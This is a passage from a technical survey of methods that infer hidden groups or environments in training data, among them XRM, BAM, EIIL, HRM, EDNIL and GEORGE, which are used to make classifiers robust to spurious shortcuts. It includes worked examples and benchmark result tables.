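The best evidence for deliberate bias comes from an ablation in which the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and everything else was left unchanged. When 99% of the digits had matching colours, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ERM. An ordinary network classified about half of the mismatched digits correctly, while the biased network did little better than random guessing on them.

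The win over group DRO is less impressive than it looks, because group DRO optimizes performance on the worst group and the table shows an average over all groups. Learning from Failure is weaker on the usual benchmarks. Pezeshki and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, both below JTT's.

Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, from web images. The training images show each action in its typical place, and the test images show it elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 51.9% with ERM to 63.0% with their method. But they deliberately kept untypical places out of the training set, so it must have contained few if any minority examples for the method to find. Much of the gain probably came from giving extra weight to hard images in general.

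### Cross-risk minimization

Learning from Failure weakens the influence of the exceptions. XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, goes further and changes their labels. It infers environments in six steps:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, the *twins*. Each twin trains only on its own half.
2. At every training step, let each twin predict the labels of the examples it does not train on.
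3. Replace an example's label with this held-out prediction, with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence.
4. Continue training on the changed labels until the twins converge.
5. Repeat this with several settings and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
6. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it, judged by its original label, and in the other environment if both are right.

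As in AFR, the held-out predictions guard against memorization, while the label changes in step 3 create the bias. If the held-out twin gives its predicted class a probability $p$ and there are $C$ classes, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes this is $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 at a confidence of $p = 0.9$ and zero at $p = 0.5$. The zero value prevents random label changes at the start of training, when the twins' predictions are near chance. If the prediction agrees with the current label, the replacement has no effect.

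A waterbird on land might belong to the first twin's half. The second twin, which has never trained on this image, predicts "landbird" with a confidence of 0.9. The label then has an 80% chance of changing at each step, so after three steps at the same confidence, the chance that the image still has its original label is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Once the label changes, the first twin trains on a picture of a forest labelled "landbird", which fits the background rule. With no exception to learn, it relies more on backgrounds, and its predictions then change the labels of similar images in the other half. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Ideally, the labels end up recording the background instead of the bird.

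On Waterbirds, almost all the changes occurred in the two minority groups. The number of changes levelled off during training, so XRM doesn't need a carefully chosen stopping point. Settings that produced more changes also led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final model, which supports the selection rule in step 5. The rule still needs a safeguard, so Pezeshki and colleagues discard any pair of twins that misclassifies a whole class.

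They also acknowledge that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as signs of wrong labels. If many labels in a dataset are wrong, the pair of twins with the most label changes might simply be the pair that corrects the most errors.

Step 6 also works on validation images, so the second stage's settings can be chosen without human group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with class labels alone, with human annotations, and with XRM's groups, and measured worst-group accuracy. Two of their datasets are new to this report. In MetaShift, the task is to distinguish cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the background is indoors or outdoors. ImageNetBG tests whether models rely on backgrounds when classifying nine types of object.

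| Benchmark | Class labels only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

XRM averages 78.1% over the seven datasets, against 70.1% for human annotations. The whole advantage comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, XRM averages 79.5% and human annotations average 80.1%. Roughly matching human annotations without using any is still a strong result, although the group DRO baseline on Waterbirds is about five points below the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues obtained.

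In the Colored MNIST result, the human annotations are the ready-made environments, in which colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. The shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time, because this version of the dataset contains random label noise. A rule based on colour is therefore more accurate than one based on shape in both environments, and it is the correct choice under group DRO's criterion. At test time colour matches the label only 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy that group DRO reached. The result does not mean that XRM recognises colours better than people do.

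XRM instead separates digits in matching colours from digits in mismatched ones. A classifier that uses only colour scores 0% in the mismatched environment, so group DRO has to use shape. An annotator who recorded the colour of each digit could have made the same division. XRM's success here also depends on shape being the core feature, and it does worse than ERM on versions of the dataset where colour is the core feature.

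Parity with human annotations also depends on the second stage. Pezeshki and colleagues tried two simpler methods in place of group DRO. When they weighted each group by the inverse of its size, XRM's groups gave 82.0% on Waterbirds and human groups gave 87.3%. When they discarded data until all groups were the same size, XRM's groups gave 77.7% and human groups 87.1% on Waterbirds, and 44.6% and 71.1% on CivilComments. Discarding data makes the results depend heavily on the size of the smallest inferred group, and group DRO seems to tolerate XRM's mistakes better.

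Another comparison used five datasets whose environments are sources of images, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, with one source held out for testing each time. The second stage was CORAL, which makes the distribution of a network's features similar across environments. Averaged over the five datasets, test accuracy was 61.1% for ERM, 62.8% with XRM's environments and 64.2% with the human-annotated ones. XRM's environments gave about half of the modest improvement over ERM that the human-annotated ones gave, and most of the shortfall came from one dataset with six sources.

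### Letting extra variables absorb the exceptions

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, keep the labels and the loss but give the model an easier way to fit the exceptions. Their method, BAM, adds a trainable vector $b_i$ for each training example to the network's output:

$$\min_{\theta,\, b_1, \dots, b_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

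Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's vector of raw class scores, and $\lambda$ controls how easily training can use the extra variables. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM. Suppose the network scores "landbird" two points higher than "waterbird" for a waterbird on land. The right label then has a probability of 12%, and the image produces a large gradient for the network's parameters. If $\lambda b_i$ adds five points in favour of "waterbird", the probability rises to 95% and the gradient almost vanishes, although the network itself has learned nothing about the bird. Majority images need little correction from their $b_i$ because the network fits them quickly.

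After this first stage, BAM removes the extra variables and collects the training examples the network misclassifies. It then gives these examples extra weight, as JTT does, but continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. On Waterbirds, continuing worked better than starting a new network for every first-stage length that Li and colleagues tried.

The extra variables matter most when the first stage runs too long. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

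| First stage | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 30$ | $\lambda = 70$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 epochs | 82.2% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 100 epochs | 75.2% | 86.9% | 88.8% |
| 120 epochs | 68.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |

With well-chosen settings, by contrast, the variables add only about 1.5 to 3 points to the 87.1% that Li and colleagues got at $\lambda = 0$. Deliberate bias in BAM is therefore mainly a substitute for accurate stopping. When both methods used group labels for validation, BAM had higher worst-group accuracy than Li and colleagues' rerun of JTT: 89.2% versus 86.8% on Waterbirds, 83.5% versus 78.7% on CelebA, and 71.2% versus 68.1% on MultiNLI.

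Li and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't need those labels. They stop the second stage when the class accuracies are closest to each other, averaging the differences over all pairs if there are more than two classes. With this rule, BAM still reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, 80.1% on CelebA and 70.8% on MultiNLI. They prove that similar accuracy on all groups implies similar accuracy on all classes, but the converse is false. On the balanced Waterbirds validation set, a model that classifies only by background is right on half of each class, so it would get a perfect score by this criterion with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The stopping rule works in their experiments because the second stage has already moved the model away from such solutions.

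Both the extra variables and the generalized cross-entropy come from research on noisy labels, where the variables were meant to absorb wrong labels. BAM's error set should therefore also contain many mislabelled examples.

### Changing the first-stage model's inputs

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) still describes it as common to train a biased ERM model and infer groups from its predictions. Recent work has found new ways to produce the bias, some using large pretrained models. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains the first-stage model on generated images that contain the shortcut. The model then classifies the real training images, and its mistakes define the groups for group DRO. Because it trains only on generated images, it cannot directly memorize the real exceptions to the shortcut. The quality of the groups depends on whether the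 generator reproduces the shortcut and leaves out the exceptions.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, build their first-stage model on CLIP, a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. They embed the class names in phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", stack the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and remove these directions from every image vector $x$:

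$$\tilde{x} = \Pi x, \qquad \Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

With two classes, this removes two of the 1,024 dimensions in the smaller CLIP model. They then train a linear classifier on $\tilde{x}$, correcting for class size so that it doesn't favour the more common class. Much of the information about the bird should now be missing, which makes the classifier rely more on the background.

Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the shortcut in a regression on all features, and $\gamma'$ its weight after the removal of part of the core features. Then

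$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

where $r_s$ is the shortcut and $r_o$ the removed features' contribution to the prediction, both after subtracting whatever the remaining core features can account for. The shortcut gains weight if the two are positively correlated. In Waterbirds they should be, since water usually accompanies waterbirds, and the background can take over some of the work that the bird's features did. The proof assumes that the projection leaves the shortcut itself intact. This may not hold in CLIP, where the vector for "waterbird" could well contain something of the water.

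On Waterbirds, the biased classifier flagged 45 of the 56 images (80.4%) in the worst group, waterbirds on land. JTT flagged 44, but its precision was 24.1%, compared with 44.3% for the biased classifier. Before any training on the dataset, CLIP misclassified only 26 of the 56. Removing the class names thus hardly increased recall on this group and mainly reduced the number of other images flagged.

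For the second stage, Zhu and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the inferred groups, with a correction for their sizes, and then add up the weights of the groups in each class. Their worst-group accuracies with the smaller CLIP model separate the effect of this stage from the effect of the deliberate bias:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
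| New second stage, first-stage model without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| New second stage, first-stage model with projection | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| New second stage, true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, most of the improvement over ERM comes from the second stage, and the projection adds less than three points. On CelebA, the projection adds 21 points and brings the result close to that obtained with true groups. Qiu and colleagues failed to separate blond men from blond women on this dataset using an ordinary network's predictions, so their finding does not apply to a biased model.

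The results carry over to a larger CLIP model, where Project-Probe-Aggregate reached 87.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 83.6% and 75.6% for JTT. However, Zhu and colleagues chose their settings on these benchmarks by worst-group validation accuracy, so unlike XRM, the method still relied on group labels for validation. It also requires classes that a short phrase can describe and that CLIP's text encoder represents well, such as "blond" or "waterbird". A diagnosis or an internal product code might not qualify.

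## Environment inference as a search for the split that most violates invariance

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), proposed by Creager and colleagues, searches directly for the split of the training data into two environments between which a biased model's predictions are least consistent. It then passes these environments to an invariant learner. Methods based on error sets, held-out confidence or biased classifiers instead score training examples one at a time and derive groups from the scores.

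### The constraint and its penalty

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of an input $x$. The *environment invariance constraint* requires that, given the representation, the label has the same expected value in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2] \qquad \text{for all } h,\, e_1,\, e_2$$

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this into a training method, IRM. For the usual losses, the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ predicts exactly this expected value. The constraint therefore holds when one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Checking that directly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step of training, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1:

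$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the model's final score, $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. Raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident. If a larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the model is under- or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive. If $w = 1$ is the best multiplier in every environment, the penalty is zero.

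The penalty can be zero even when the constraint is violated, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel out underconfidence on others within an environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants of Colored MNIST, including some in which colour is the invariant feature.

### Turning the penalty around

IRM fixes the environments and looks for a model with a small penalty. EIIL first does the opposite:

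1. Train a first-stage model $\tilde\Phi$ with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to environment 1 and $1 - q_i$ of belonging to environment 2. Starting from random values, adjust these probabilities to make the penalty of $\tilde\Phi$ as large as possible.
3. Draw each example's environment from its final probability, and train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO on the result.

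Writing $q_i(e)$ for the probability of environment $e$, the second step solves

$$\max_q \sum_{e} \Big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

The search has one parameter per training example, which is few compared with a typical neural network. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took 0.4% longer than group DRO alone. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit.

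Their central proposition is that when the first-stage model uses only the shortcut, no split violates the constraint more than the one that separates examples where shortcut and label agree from those where they disagree. The proof is short when the shortcut and label have two values each. Among examples with the same shortcut value, say all red digits, the constraint compares the share of class 1 in the two environments, and two shares can differ by at most 1. If red usually goes with class 1, every red digit in the "agree" environment belongs to class 1 and every red digit in the "disagree" environment to class 0, so the difference is exactly 1. Green digits give the same difference in the opposite direction, so no other split can violate the constraint more.

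A split that exposes the shortcut is useful only if the core feature is invariant across it. Waterbirds is a favourable case, since waterbirds make up 23.2% of the images with matching backgrounds and 23.3% of those with mismatched backgrounds. On CelebA, the "agree" environment would contain blond women and non-blond men, and roughly a quarter of them would be blond. In the "disagree" environment, with blond men and non-blond women, only 1.9% would be blond. If a model recognised hair colour well but imperfectly, its "blond" predictions would be correct more often in the first environment than in the second, so the invariance constraint would penalise relying on hair colour too.

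### Eight coloured digits

Suppose digits 0 to 4 are class 0 and digits 5 to 9 are class 1. The training set contains a red 5, 7, 9 and 2, and a green 0, 1, 4 and 8. Red indicates class 1 and green indicates class 0, except for the red 2 and the green 8. A model that uses only colour gives red digits a 75% probability of class 1 and green digits 25%, which is correct on average for each colour.

Each of the six digits that the model classifies correctly contributes $-0.27$ to the derivative with respect to $w$, because more confidence would lower its loss. Each of the two mistakes contributes $+0.82$, because more confidence would raise its loss. The contributions sum to zero over all eight digits. EIIL's objective adds them up within each environment, takes the absolute value of each sum, and divides by eight.

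| Split into two environments | Class 1 among red digits | Class 1 among green digits | EIIL's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 0, 1 / 9, 2, 4, 8 | 100% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0.27 |
| Colour agrees / disagrees: 5, 7, 9, 0, 1, 4 / 2, 8 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.41 |
| By class: 5, 7, 9, 8 / 0, 1, 4, 2 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 |

The split by agreement has the highest possible value because all contributions within each environment have the same sign, so none cancel. As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, colour then predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so an invariant learner has to rely on shape.

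The split by class violates the constraint just as much, yet its penalty is zero. It is also useless for invariant learning, because every example in an environment has the same label. With some label noise, a 7 belongs to class 1 in one environment and to class 0 in the other, so shape violates invariance as well as colour. The proposition establishes only that the split by agreement is *a* worst split, and this example shows that it need not be the only one.

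### Bins, confident models and error sets

Creager and colleagues also give a shortcut for the search. They sort the examples into bins in which the first-stage model's predictions are nearly the same. Within each bin, they assign class 1 examples to one environment and class 0 examples to the other. The expected label within the bin is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, which is the largest possible violation of invariance.

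A very confident model fills only two bins, one with predictions near class 1 and one with predictions near class 0. Its mistakes are the class 0 examples in the first bin and the class 1 examples in the second. If the mistakes from both bins go to the same environment, that environment is the error set. The constraint alone also allows each bin's mistakes to be grouped with the other bin's correct predictions, which produces the useless split by class. On Colored MNIST, the binning version divided the data into mistakes and correct predictions, and the final model reached 69.0%, slightly more than the 68.4% from the full search.

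The full search has the same optimum under broader conditions. For a two-class model with a single score and cross-entropy loss, more confidence lowers the loss on every correct prediction and raises it on every wrong one. The published objective is therefore largest when all mistakes are in one environment and all correct predictions in the other, however confident the model is. EIIL's first stage, like JTT's, thus depends on the first-stage model's mistakes revealing the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST until ERM learned shape instead of colour, EIIL failed.

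The remaining difference from JTT is how the error set is used. JTT gives the mistakes a fixed extra weight, and the right weight depends on the data. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training images, so colour becomes uninformative when those images count $85/15 \approx 5.7$ times as much as the others. A smaller weight leaves colour useful to the final model, while a larger one rewards predicting the opposite of the label that usually goes with the colour. Learning from Failure, which also weights examples by a biased model's losses, seems to have overweighted the mistakes. Creager and colleagues report that it scored 15.0% on the training images and 90.0% on the test images, where the link with colour is reversed, and conclude that it had learned an "anti-color" classifier. IRM averages the loss within each environment and counts the two environments equally,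 which automatically gives the mistakes the balancing weight. Its penalty then discourages any remaining use of colour, in either direction.

An ablation on the Adult-Confounded dataset separates the effect of weighting the inferred environments equally from the effect of the invariance penalty. The task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training set have high incomes, with the proportions reversed in the test set. IRM with randomly assigned environments had a test accuracy of 17.6%, because random halves of the data have the same link between sex and income. Using inferred environments without the penalty raised accuracy to 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. Most of the improvement came from weighting the two inferred environments equally,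 which is close to what JTT does, and the other 10.6 points came from the invariance penalty.

### What EIIL achieved

| Benchmark | ERM | EIIL | With supplied environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

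The Waterbirds result is the most informative of the four. EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap to group DRO with true groups, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. But Creager and colleagues had to stop training the first-stage model after one epoch because longer training gave worse results. They also took the second stage's settings from earlier work that had chosen them using the balanced validation set.

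The CivilComments result provides no evidence about inferred groups. Creager and colleagues split the comments by the first-stage model's errors and chose that model by worst-group validation accuracy. The model they selected gives every comment the same label, so its errors are all the comments in the other class. EIIL therefore amounted to running group DRO on the class labels, as they acknowledge. This is the same split by class as with the eight digits, and it helped only because group DRO, unlike IRM, can use it to balance the classes.

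On Adult-Confounded, EIIL also scored well above adversarially reweighted learning (61.3%), which uses a second network to learn which examples deserve more weight. Creager and colleagues tuned each method by trying up to 20 settings on the test set, which they say makes all the accuracies too optimistic but leaves the ranking meaningful.

### Why inferred environments can beat supplied ones

EIIL did slightly better on Colored MNIST than IRM did with the environments supplied with the dataset, and the margin is even smaller against the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues originally measured for IRM. The improvement makes sense, though, because the expected label for a given colour differs by only 0.1 between the supplied environments (80% and 90% matching colours), but by 1 when examples are split by whether colour and label agree.

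The IRMv1 penalty magnifies this difference. A model that uses only colour would be right 85% of the time on the combined data, so its best confidence is also 85%. It would be slightly overconfident in one supplied environment and slightly underconfident in the other, for a total penalty of 0.015. With the environments split by agreement, the same model has a penalty of 2.24, about 150 times as much, so invariant training discourages the use of colour far more strongly.

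Supplied environments can also hide a shortcut completely. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind JTT) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs, each signed by one of two photographers, Irma and Eric. In both supplied environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. In one environment, Irma signed 90% of the cats and Eric 90% of the dogs, and in the other it is the reverse. An invariant learner rejects the signature because its link with the label changes between environments, but it does not reject the background, whose link with the label is equally strong in both. Only a finer division, in which some environments show cats on grass and dogs in water, would reveal that the background is a shortcut.

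### Methods that alternate the two steps

EIIL infers its environments once, from a model that may be a poor guide. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), the method of Liu, Hu and colleagues, goes back and forth between the two steps instead. One module takes the current environments and learns which input features predict the label in the same way in all of them. The other module takes the rejected features, written $\Psi$, and sorts the data into $K$ environments according to how those features relate to the label. It fits a separate prediction function $f_j$ for each environment and assigns an example to environment $j$ with probability

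$$P(e_j \mid \Psi, y) = \frac{q_j \exp\!\big(-(y - f_j(\Psi))^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp\!\big(-(y - f_k(\Psi))^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}$$

where $q_j$ is the overall weight of environment $j$. Each example thus tends to go to the environment whose function predicts it best. For the eight digits, with colour as the only rejected feature, two functions would suffice: "red means class 1" and "red means class 0". The first fits six digits and the second the other two, which is again the split by agreement.

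The process starts with all features in $\Psi$. As the first module removes the reliable ones, the second can focus on the shortcuts, and the clearer environments help the first module. Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that if either module has found the ideal answer, one exists for the other. Their proof does not show that the process reaches that point from an ordinary start.

Their simulations suggest that repetition matters. In one of them, the label influences the shortcut features, and the strength of this influence varies over three training and seven test environments. The prediction errors in the easiest training environment and the hardest test environment were:

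| Method | Easiest training environment | Hardest test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 1.884 |
| IRM with true environments | 0.306 | 0.392 |
| HRM, one round | 1.060 | 1.430 |
| HRM | 0.317 | 0.320 |

When stopped after one round, HRM did worse than ERM on the hardest environment, while the full method was nearly as accurate there as in training. EIIL's final model relied on the shortcut more than ERM did, which shows how much harm wrongly inferred environments can do. On three real datasets, about car insurance, incomes and house prices, HRM did best in 16 of 18 test environments. But it selects among the raw input columns, which makes sense for tabular data but not for image pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method to features derived from a neural network, though this requires considerably more computation.

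Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, make the same idea practical for large networks. Their method, EDNIL, replaces the separate functions with a single network that has one output head per environment. Each example is assigned to the head with the lowest loss on it, using a formula that matches HRM's when the loss is squared error and the environments have equal weights. The network is trained with three losses. The first makes the heads differ, so that each example fits one head well and the others badly. The second keeps the environments independent of the label. The third keeps core features out of the split by penalizing differences between environments in the average loss of the current invariant model, which is held fixed. Training alternates between the network and the invariant model.

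The loss against label dependence guards against splitting the data by class. On the EDNIL paper's version of Adult-Confounded, the full method reached 77.5% on the reversed test set. Removing the label-dependence loss lowered the result to 41.3%, about the same as ERM, because the environments followed the labels. Removing only the loss that protects core features lowered it to 72.5%.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods under the hardest test condition of each of four datasets. SNLI consists of sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI, and in its hardest examples the second sentence alone suggests the wrong answer. The last column shows results for IRM with environments they built using knowledge of the shortcut.

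| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (20% label noise) | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL matches the ideal environments when the shortcut is a single colour, and closes just over half of the gap on Waterbirds and less than half on SNLI. EIIL falls below ERM on both Waterbirds and SNLI, whereas Creager and colleagues obtained an 18-point gain on Waterbirds. The two studies used different networks, but the choice of settings probably explains much of the contradiction. Huang and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with the same skew as the training data. On such data, EIIL scored 95.8% with a first-stage model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps,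 so someone without group labels would choose the 500-step model, even though the 100-step model separates backgrounds better. EDNIL's results varied less with the length of this initial training.

EDNIL still relies on assumptions about how the data arose. Huang and colleagues take its two conditions for good environments from work on ZIN, a method that uses additional information from people because unlabelled data alone is not always enough to determine the right environments.

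### Recent variants

Some newer methods also choose environments by how well the data in them can be predicted. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) does this for physical and other systems that change over time. It assigns each recorded trajectory to an environment so as to minimize the combined prediction error, without knowing the number of environments in advance. This is the opposite of EIIL's objective, which is to find the assignment under which a fixed model most violates invariance. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) still uses the existence of an invariant representation to motivate diverse environments, but its theoretical guarantees don't require such a representation to exist.

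*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check on constructed environments before invariant learning begins. At least one input feature must carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment, on the grounds that the penalty would otherwise have nothing to act on. The environments it constructs exceed this threshold by a factor of seven or more. The check suits environments that differ in their inputs, but it would reject the best split of the eight digits. The "agree" environment contains three quarters of the red digits and three quarters of the green ones, and the same is true of high and low digits, so neither colour nor shape by itself carries any information about the environment. The two environments differ in the link between colour and label, which a test of inputs alone can't detect.

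## Clustering learned representations

Error sets and environment inference both depend on how a model's predictions relate to the labels. Clustering methods look for groups in the network's internal representations, so they can find a group even if the model classifies every example in it correctly.

A *hidden subclass* is a distinct kind of example that the labels do not separate from the rest of its class. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) mentions a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in images without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the images without one mostly show untreated patients and are the clinically important ones. Waterbirds on land are also a hidden subclass. But a subclass need not involve a shortcut, and may just be rare or hard to classify.

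Clustering relies on the premise that a network trained in the ordinary way, without subclass labels, still separates subclasses in its *feature space*, the space of its last hidden layer's values. The network predicts the class from these values alone, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, it would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ, and Sohoni and colleagues show that a larger gap implies more separation. A clustering algorithm may still miss the difference if other variation in the features obscures it.

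Clustering features can separate groups that error-based inference cannot. In ISIC, a dataset of benign and malignant skin lesions, about 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch. An ordinary network classified every benign image correctly, so an error set could not separate those with a patch from those without. Clustering the features did separate them, and the clusters of images without a patch, taken together, had a precision and a recall of more than 97%.

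### GEORGE

The method of Sohoni and colleagues, called GEORGE, has six steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels.
2. Record the last hidden layer's values for every example.
3. Reduce them to one or two dimensions, either with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together, or by keeping only the *loss component*, the position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.
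4. Cluster each class separately, trying two to ten clusters, and keep the number with the highest silhouette score.
5. Split each cluster into five, and keep the pieces that score better than before and are not too small. GEORGE skips this step for the one-dimensional loss component.
6. Run group DRO with the clusters as groups, and choose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation set.

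The silhouette score of an example $i$ compares its average distance $a_i$ to the other members of its cluster with its average distance $b_i$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means that the example lies deep inside a well-separated cluster. The score requires no group labels.

Sohoni and colleagues checked the clusters against known subclasses. In one of their datasets, U-MNIST, the task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five, and they removed 95% of the 8s from the training set.

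| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST: digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |

These values are lower bounds that held in 80% of training runs for the digit 8 and in every run for the others. Recall is high, but precision on Waterbirds is low, so up to four fifths of the cluster meant for waterbirds on land were waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 63.3% with ERM to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, and from 93.9% to 95.7% on U-MNIST. With the true subclasses, group DRO reached 89.3% on CelebA and 96.8% on U-MNIST.

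The Waterbirds and CelebA results are weak evidence for clustering, because GEORGE used only the loss component there. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially amounts to picking the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore close to an error-based method on these two benchmarks.

GEORGE clustered UMAP features on U-MNIST and ISIC. In 60% of U-MNIST runs, it divided the 7s into two clusters with different handwriting styles. In 70% of ISIC runs, it further divided the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images had required a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues had not specified this subclass beforehand.

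Finding the subclass did not improve the model. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one. ERM's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign images were limited to those that had required a biopsy. GEORGE scored 0.876 on this subset, and group DRO with the true patch labels scored 0.875. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder to classify, which reweighting cannot change. The clusters were still useful for showing that the overall AUROC was too optimistic for difficult cases.

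### When clusters follow the wrong feature

Suppose a network's features for 100 pictures of waterbirds come down to two numbers, one for the background and one for the lighting. On each background, half the pictures are dark and half are bright. The standard algorithm *k-means*, set to find two clusters, looks for the division that leaves the smallest total squared distance between the pictures and the centres of their clusters. Separating a share $p$ of $n$ pictures from the rest, when the two parts lie a distance $D$ apart, reduces this total by

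$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,D^2$$

The reduction depends on the size of the smaller part as well as on the distance.

| Pictures on land | Background gap | Lighting gap | Total left if divided by background | Total left if divided by lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | 900 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 61 |

When half the pictures are on land, k-means splits them by background only if the background gap is larger than the lighting gap. When only four of the 100 pictures are on land, it splits them by lighting even though the background gap is twice as large. Each cluster then contains 48 pictures on water and two on land, the same 4% as the whole class, so group DRO on these clusters would give the waterbirds on land no extra weight. In the real training set, 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on land, and the background gap would have to be about 2.3 times the lighting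 gap for k-means to split them by background.

A third cluster solves the problem in this example, because the best division into three isolates the four pictures on land and leaves a total of only 4. But real features vary in many ways at once, and a small group may remain hidden until there are many clusters. Sohoni and colleagues saw that standard algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so GEORGE splits its clusters again. Too many clusters are also harmful, because they break up meaningful groups. On U-MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters per class, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

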